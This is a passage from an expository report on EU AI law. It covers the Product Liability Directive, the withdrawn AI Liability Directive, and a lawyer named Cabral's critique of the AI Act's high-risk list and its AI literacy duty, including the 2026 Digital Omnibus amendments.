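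Some are likely to continue. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could make the presumption for difficult cases easier for claimants to use, and Reed Smith suggests that courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this. Many states are also late in putting the directive into national law. By August 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and Portugal, Cabral's country, had made no known progress. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on 4 December that the Austrian government had still not sent a bill to parliament.

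The deadline is 9 December 2026. The new rules, as corrected, cover products placed on the market after 8 December, one day earlier than originally stated. A directive generally cannot impose duties on private companies until national law does. People injured in a country that misses the deadline may therefore have to rely on the old rules for a while, although courts must interpret those rules in line with the new directive as far as possible.

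### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive alongside the new product liability rules. It was meant to help people suing under national laws that require them to prove fault, by giving them access to evidence and letting courts presume a causal link unless the defendant disproved it. It would not have created a new right to compensation.

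It was broader than product liability in some respects. As EUbusiness explained, it covered claims by businesses as well as individuals, against anyone whose fault influenced the AI system, for any damage recognised in national law, including harm from discrimination. The woman rejected by the recruitment machine could have used it against a careless employer or developer.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement on it, and formally withdrew it later that year. Chambers' *The EU’s Approach to AI Liability* describes a broader move away from liability reform towards rules that companies must follow before anything goes wrong. Bird & Bird's *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD* names the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive as the two key instruments that remain.

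Cabral's published work on liability mainly concerns defective products. In his thesis, three years before the AI Liability Directive was proposed, he also said he would welcome EU rules on some other kinds of liability for AI. His CV lists no publication on the directive. VdA's note *Proposal for a Directive on AI Liability* (October 2022) names only the firm as its author, and he had left the firm the year before.

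The debate continued after the withdrawal. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), a study for its legal affairs committee, recommends strict liability for high-risk AI systems, with a single operator responsible for each. It argues that this would prevent national laws from diverging, which was also Cabral's concern. Strict liability could also help a victim who cannot show that a product was defective. In *New product liability in the Age of AI*, de Boiscuille concludes that the current reform brings AI within product liability but adapts only partly to the problems of proof.

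In October 2026, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for new rules in an interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* Later that month, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Parliament was divided. One Green member said nobody calls a phone charger innovative if it explodes in your house.

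The EU could reasonably stop at the new directive for now. It already makes AI developers liable without fault, and no court has yet had a chance to apply its presumptions. Another law could add costs for small companies before anyone knows whether the existing one works, and Cabral warned in 2018 that overly strict liability could drive innovation out of the EU. But waiting will not help people whose losses the directive excludes, such as the rejected job applicant. A narrower law that made fault easier to prove, as the withdrawn proposal would have done, could be enough to help her without imposing strict liability for all high-risk AI.

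## How has he judged the EU's AI Act?

Cabral mainly criticises the AI Act for relying on a list of high-risk uses, which the Commission can extend only within eight areas. He would have preferred a test in which providers assess the risk of each system. He also argues that the Act's duty to train staff in AI covers fewer companies than it seems to. He made both arguments in papers he wrote in 2025, before he joined the Commission. The EU amended the Act in 2026 but kept the list. It also weakened the training duty, though not in the way he had suggested.

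He had been critical of the Act since his 2021 EU Law Live article on the proposal. VdA, his firm at the time, predicted in an unsigned note on the proposal that the Commission would probably expand the list of high-risk uses over time. By 2025, Cabral doubted that the Commission's power to do so was broad enough.

### Two routes to high-risk status

His fullest criticism is in *Rethinking the List-Based Approach to High-Risk Systems under the AI Act*, published in the *Nordic Journal of European Law*. He begins with how the Act classifies systems as high-risk.

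Article 6(1) sets out one route to high-risk status, based on product safety law. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment before sale. In this assessment, an outside body checks that the product meets the legal requirements.

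The other route to high-risk status is Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Each area lists specific uses. Employment, for example, includes filtering job applications and deciding on promotions, while essential services include credit scoring, pricing life and health insurance, and prioritising emergency calls. A system used in one of these areas is not automatically high-risk, so software that draws up a school's timetable would probably not count.

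A system on the Annex III list is also exempt from high-risk classification under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk. Examples include systems that perform a narrow procedural task or only do preparatory work for an assessment. The provider decides whether the exemption applies and has to document its reasons.

### How the Commission can change the list

Under Article 7, the Commission can amend Annex III by delegated act, a measure that changes limited parts of an EU law without a full legislative procedure. The European Parliament or the Council can block the measure within three months, or six if either asks for more time. Every year, the Commission must consider whether Annex III needs changing.

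To add a use to the list, the Commission must show that the use belongs to one of the eight areas and poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as that of the uses already listed. It can also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, if this does not lower the overall level of protection. Other provisions let it widen or narrow the Article 6(3) exemptions, but it cannot use them to add anything to the list.

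Cabral objects to the condition about areas. The Commission cannot add a dangerous new use that falls outside all eight areas, even if the harm is obvious. Other laws, such as the GDPR, might still apply, but the AI Act's high-risk duties would not.

The EU could then amend the Act through the ordinary legislative procedure. Cabral thinks this could take too long and might reopen arguments about the whole law. He points out that even a very narrow amendment to the EU's Cybersecurity Act took more than a year and a half. Legislators could instead change Annex III as part of another law on the same type of AI. This would make a general renegotiation less likely, but they would need a suitable law to attach the change to. They could also extend product safety legislation to the new system, but that could be costly or pointless for software that has little in common with regulated products such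 as lifts.

### A chatbot outside the eight areas

Suppose a company plans to sell an AI companion app for lonely teenagers. It works only by text, makes no medical claims and learns what keeps each user talking. Some users could come to depend on it, and a bad answer to a teenager thinking about suicide could be fatal.

Under the present rules, the company checks the app against Annexes I and III. The app is probably not a regulated product under Annex I, and companionship is not one of the areas in Annex III, so the app is not high-risk. The company must make sure users know they are talking to an AI, and it must not use the harmful manipulation that the Act bans. The Act does not require it to set up the risk management or human oversight that a high-risk system needs. Even if reports of harm accumulated, the Commission could not add companion apps to the high-risk list by delegated act.

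Under Cabral's method, the company would have to assess the app's risks itself. Given the users' age and the possible harm, an honest assessment would probably find it high-risk. The company could then accept the extra duties or make the app safer, for example by limiting it to adults and passing conversations about suicide to a trained person. If these changes reduced the risk enough, the extra duties would no longer apply. Cabral sees this incentive to reduce risk as an advantage of his method in borderline cases.

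Uses already on the list would be presumed high-risk. The provider of a tool that filters job applications, for example, could rebut that presumption only on the grounds in Article 6(3). The product safety route would stay as it is.

Cabral says the Act already contains the building blocks for his test. He suggests adapting the fundamental rights impact assessment, which he compares to the GDPR's data protection impact assessment. This would take more work than he implies. Under the Act, certain deployers, such as public bodies, carry out the assessment for systems that are already high-risk. Cabral would have providers use it to determine whether a system is high-risk. He does not say which questions they should answer or how much risk would make a system high-risk, and the companion app's classification would depend on both.

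### Would a test be more predictable than a list?

Cabral thinks a test could give businesses more certainty than a list, even though lists are meant to provide it. A company that takes years to develop a product could assess it early and plan for the result. With a list, it might release the product assuming it is not high-risk, and legislators might then react to a scare by imposing new duties. His example is general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, the Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on them, and the Parliament and the Council added one during the negotiations.

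He is right that a list can change, but he underestimates how useful it is in the meantime. The maker of a spam filter can check Annex III today and see that spam filters are not listed. Under his test, the company would presumably have to assess the filter and be ready to defend the result. Companies with similar products might reach different conclusions, and so might authorities in different countries. Cabral does not estimate the cost of these assessments, which matters most for small companies.

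He considers the objection that his test would give providers too much power, since they would decide whether the strictest rules apply to their own products. He replies that the presumption would keep protection at its present level, and that cooperation and enforcement would limit abuse. He adds that providers know their systems best, and that a company outside a closed list has little reason to reduce risks further.

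The presumption is a good answer for systems already on the list, but it does nothing for systems like the companion app, which are the reason for his proposal. The app's provider would have a commercial interest in rating the risk as low, and an authority might not look at the assessment until someone had been hurt. Still, the app would be no less regulated than it is now, and the authority would at least have an assessment to check. The Act already lets providers decide whether they qualify for an exemption under Article 6(3), so self-assessment would not be a new principle.

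Another possible objection is that the Commission would lose the flexibility it has under Article 7. Cabral replies that this flexibility is already inadequate because it is limited to the eight areas. He adds that legislators could give the Commission a quick procedure for amending the presumptions, and that the Commission could publish guidance for providers. This is his strongest reply, and it could help with the companion app too. If the Commission could extend the presumption to any use, it could respond to evidence of harm without waiting for a new law. However, the EU treaties allow delegated acts to change only the non-essential elements of a law, and opponents could argue that a new high-risk area is essential.

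He largely accepted the objection that changing the Act would create legal uncertainty. The Act had only entered into force on 1 August 2024, and he thought amending it so soon would be "highly damaging" to the expectations of companies preparing for it. So he did not call for an immediate change. The Commission has to report by 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, on whether Annex III needs new or broader areas. Cabral wanted it to propose his test if a review found the areas inadequate. If legislators had to reopen the Act earlier to add an area, he thought they should adopt the test then.

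This is a sensible compromise, though it means accepting the gap he describes for several years.

Other scholars had already criticised how the Act classifies risk. Asress Adimi Gikay and colleagues wrote in 2023, before the text was final, about "systemic flaws and practical challenges" in the rules on high-risk systems. Cabral cites them as background but does not discuss their arguments. Martin Ebers, a law professor, argued in 2024 that important parts of the Act were not truly risk-based, partly because it fixes its categories in advance and does not properly weigh risks against benefits. Cabral does not cite him. Both Ebers and Cabral distrust fixed categories, but Ebers also worried about regulating harmless systems too heavily, while Cabral concentrates on dangerous systems that the list misses. Ebers thought the EU could correct much of this when applying the Act, with the help of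 guidelines and delegated acts, but neither of these would add the companion app to the list.

### The draft guidelines of May 2026

Companies have had trouble applying even the existing list. Article 6(5) required the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. According to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026), these were due by 2 February 2026, but the Commission published only a draft, on 19 May. The draft (European Commission, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, 2026) is meant to help providers, deployers and national authorities apply Article 6 in the same way.

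The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), the part of the guidelines on general principles, makes clear that the guidelines are not binding. Only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The guidelines cannot add an area to Annex III, but they could reduce uncertainty about whether borderline uses fall within the list. Cabral had suggested similar guidance to support his own test.

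*Draft high risk guidelines* (2026), in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gave 23 July as the end of the consultation and forecast a final version of the guidelines by the end of the year. The Commission appears not to have adopted one by early December.

### The Act reopened

The EU amended the Act before 2028. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, and the Parliament and the Council adopted it in July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The regulation postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for systems under the product safety route to 2 August 2028. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III duties were due to apply.

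The delay happened mainly because the EU and its member states were not ready. Many national authorities were not in place, and the technical standards that companies could use to show compliance were late. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management, according to the European Parliament.

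The Omnibus left Article 7 and the areas in Annex III unchanged and did not introduce Cabral's test. It did not meet his condition for adopting the test early either, because legislators were not adding a high-risk area. They did change the product safety route. For example, an AI system that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. According to the recitals, the old definition was not clear enough for providers to tell whether it covered them. This supports Cabral's point that a list does not always give companies certainty, because they still have to interpret its wording.

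The Omnibus is evidence against his view of how quickly the Act can be amended. Legislators took less than eight months to pass a much broader amendment than the one to the Cybersecurity Act, though they had an unusually pressing deadline and might not move as fast to add a single high-risk use. His worry that an amendment would spread to other parts of the Act looks more justified. The Omnibus makes 43 numbered changes, including a ban on AI systems for creating sexual images of people without their consent. But it was broad from the beginning, so it is weak evidence of whether a narrow proposal would stay narrow.

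The postponement also makes the 2028 review less useful for his purposes. By the August 2028 deadline, the Commission will have had eight months of experience with the Annex III duties instead of two years. It could still find that an area is missing from the list, since that depends more on what new AI systems do than on how well companies comply, but it will know less about whether the list works in practice.

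### Who has to train their staff?

In a February 2025 post on the EU Law Analysis blog, Cabral argued that the Act's AI literacy duty does not cover every AI system. The duty, set out in Article 4, began to apply on 2 February 2025. It originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had "a sufficient level of AI literacy".

Cabral argues that Article 4, on AI literacy, applies only to AI systems that are prohibited, high-risk or subject to transparency rules. The article appears to cover all AI systems, because it is among the Act's general provisions and mentions no risk category, and the Act defines an AI system very broadly. But Cabral relies on the definition of AI literacy in Article 3(56), which refers to the skills and knowledge that people need to use AI in an informed way, "taking into account their respective rights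 and obligations" under the Act. He says the Act gives nobody any rights or obligations in relation to other systems, so the definition has nothing to apply to, and Article 4 cannot apply without the definition.

A company whose only AI is a spam filter would therefore have no duty to train anyone. That result is reasonable, but the argument for it is weak. "Taking into account" normally introduces something to consider, not a condition that must be met. The definition also includes awareness of AI's opportunities, risks and possible harm, which staff can have whatever the system's category. The argument is also partly circular, because Article 4 is itself an obligation. Cabral can say the Act imposes no obligations on users of a spam filter only if he already assumes that Article 4 does not cover them.

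The Commission took a broad view of Article 4 in questions and answers it published in May 2025. It said that a company whose employees use ChatGPT to write advertisements or translate texts has to comply with the article, and should tell those employees about risks such as invented facts. This is consistent with Cabral's interpretation, which covers chatbots because they are subject to the Act's transparency rules. The recitals of the Omnibus are harder to reconcile with his interpretation, because they describe the original Article 4 as an obligation on "all providers and deployers of AI systems". Recitals are not binding, and legislators did not change Article 3(56), so he could still make his argument in court, but it would probably fail.

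The exemption would save companies less than it seems to. Cabral advises those that want to rely on it to identify all their AI systems and check that each is outside the risk categories. They may also need to train staff under the GDPR if their AI uses personal data, because a data controller has to be able to show that it processes data lawfully. Under Article 26, people who oversee high-risk systems need deeper, more specialised knowledge than general AI literacy.

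### A duty without its own fine

Cabral also noticed that the Act's list of fines does not cover breaches of Article 4. Authorities could use other powers, but he found it strange to create an obligation without arguably the main means of enforcing it. He wondered whether authorities would prioritise a duty that legislators had not considered important enough to include. Member states could introduce their own penalties, but he warned that these might differ between countries. He saw little prospect of people enforcing the duty through claims for damages, including under the new Product Liability Directive.

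Paolini e Silva, Tamo-Larrieux and Ammann (2025) also thought the duty was weak. A month earlier, they had called it a "weakened norm" in the subtitle of *AI Literacy Under the AI Act*.

The European Union further weakened the AI literacy obligation in Article 4 through the Omnibus. Providers and deployers must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff, but they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The Commission and the member states must help them, and the Commission must also publish practical examples. According to the recitals, strict obligations did not suit every kind of company and burdened smaller ones in particular. Cabral's interpretation would have exempted some of those companies completely, while the new Article 4 reduces the obligation for all of them.

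Breaches of Article 4 are still missing from the general list of fines. However, the Omnibus lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises some AI systems directly, fine certain companies for breaching any applicable provision of the Act, including those not on the list. This power covers systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, with some exceptions, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. On that wording, a large AI developer could be fined for doing nothing to support its employees' AI literacy. An ordinary company that only uses the developer's chatbot would face a fine only if its member state had introduced one.
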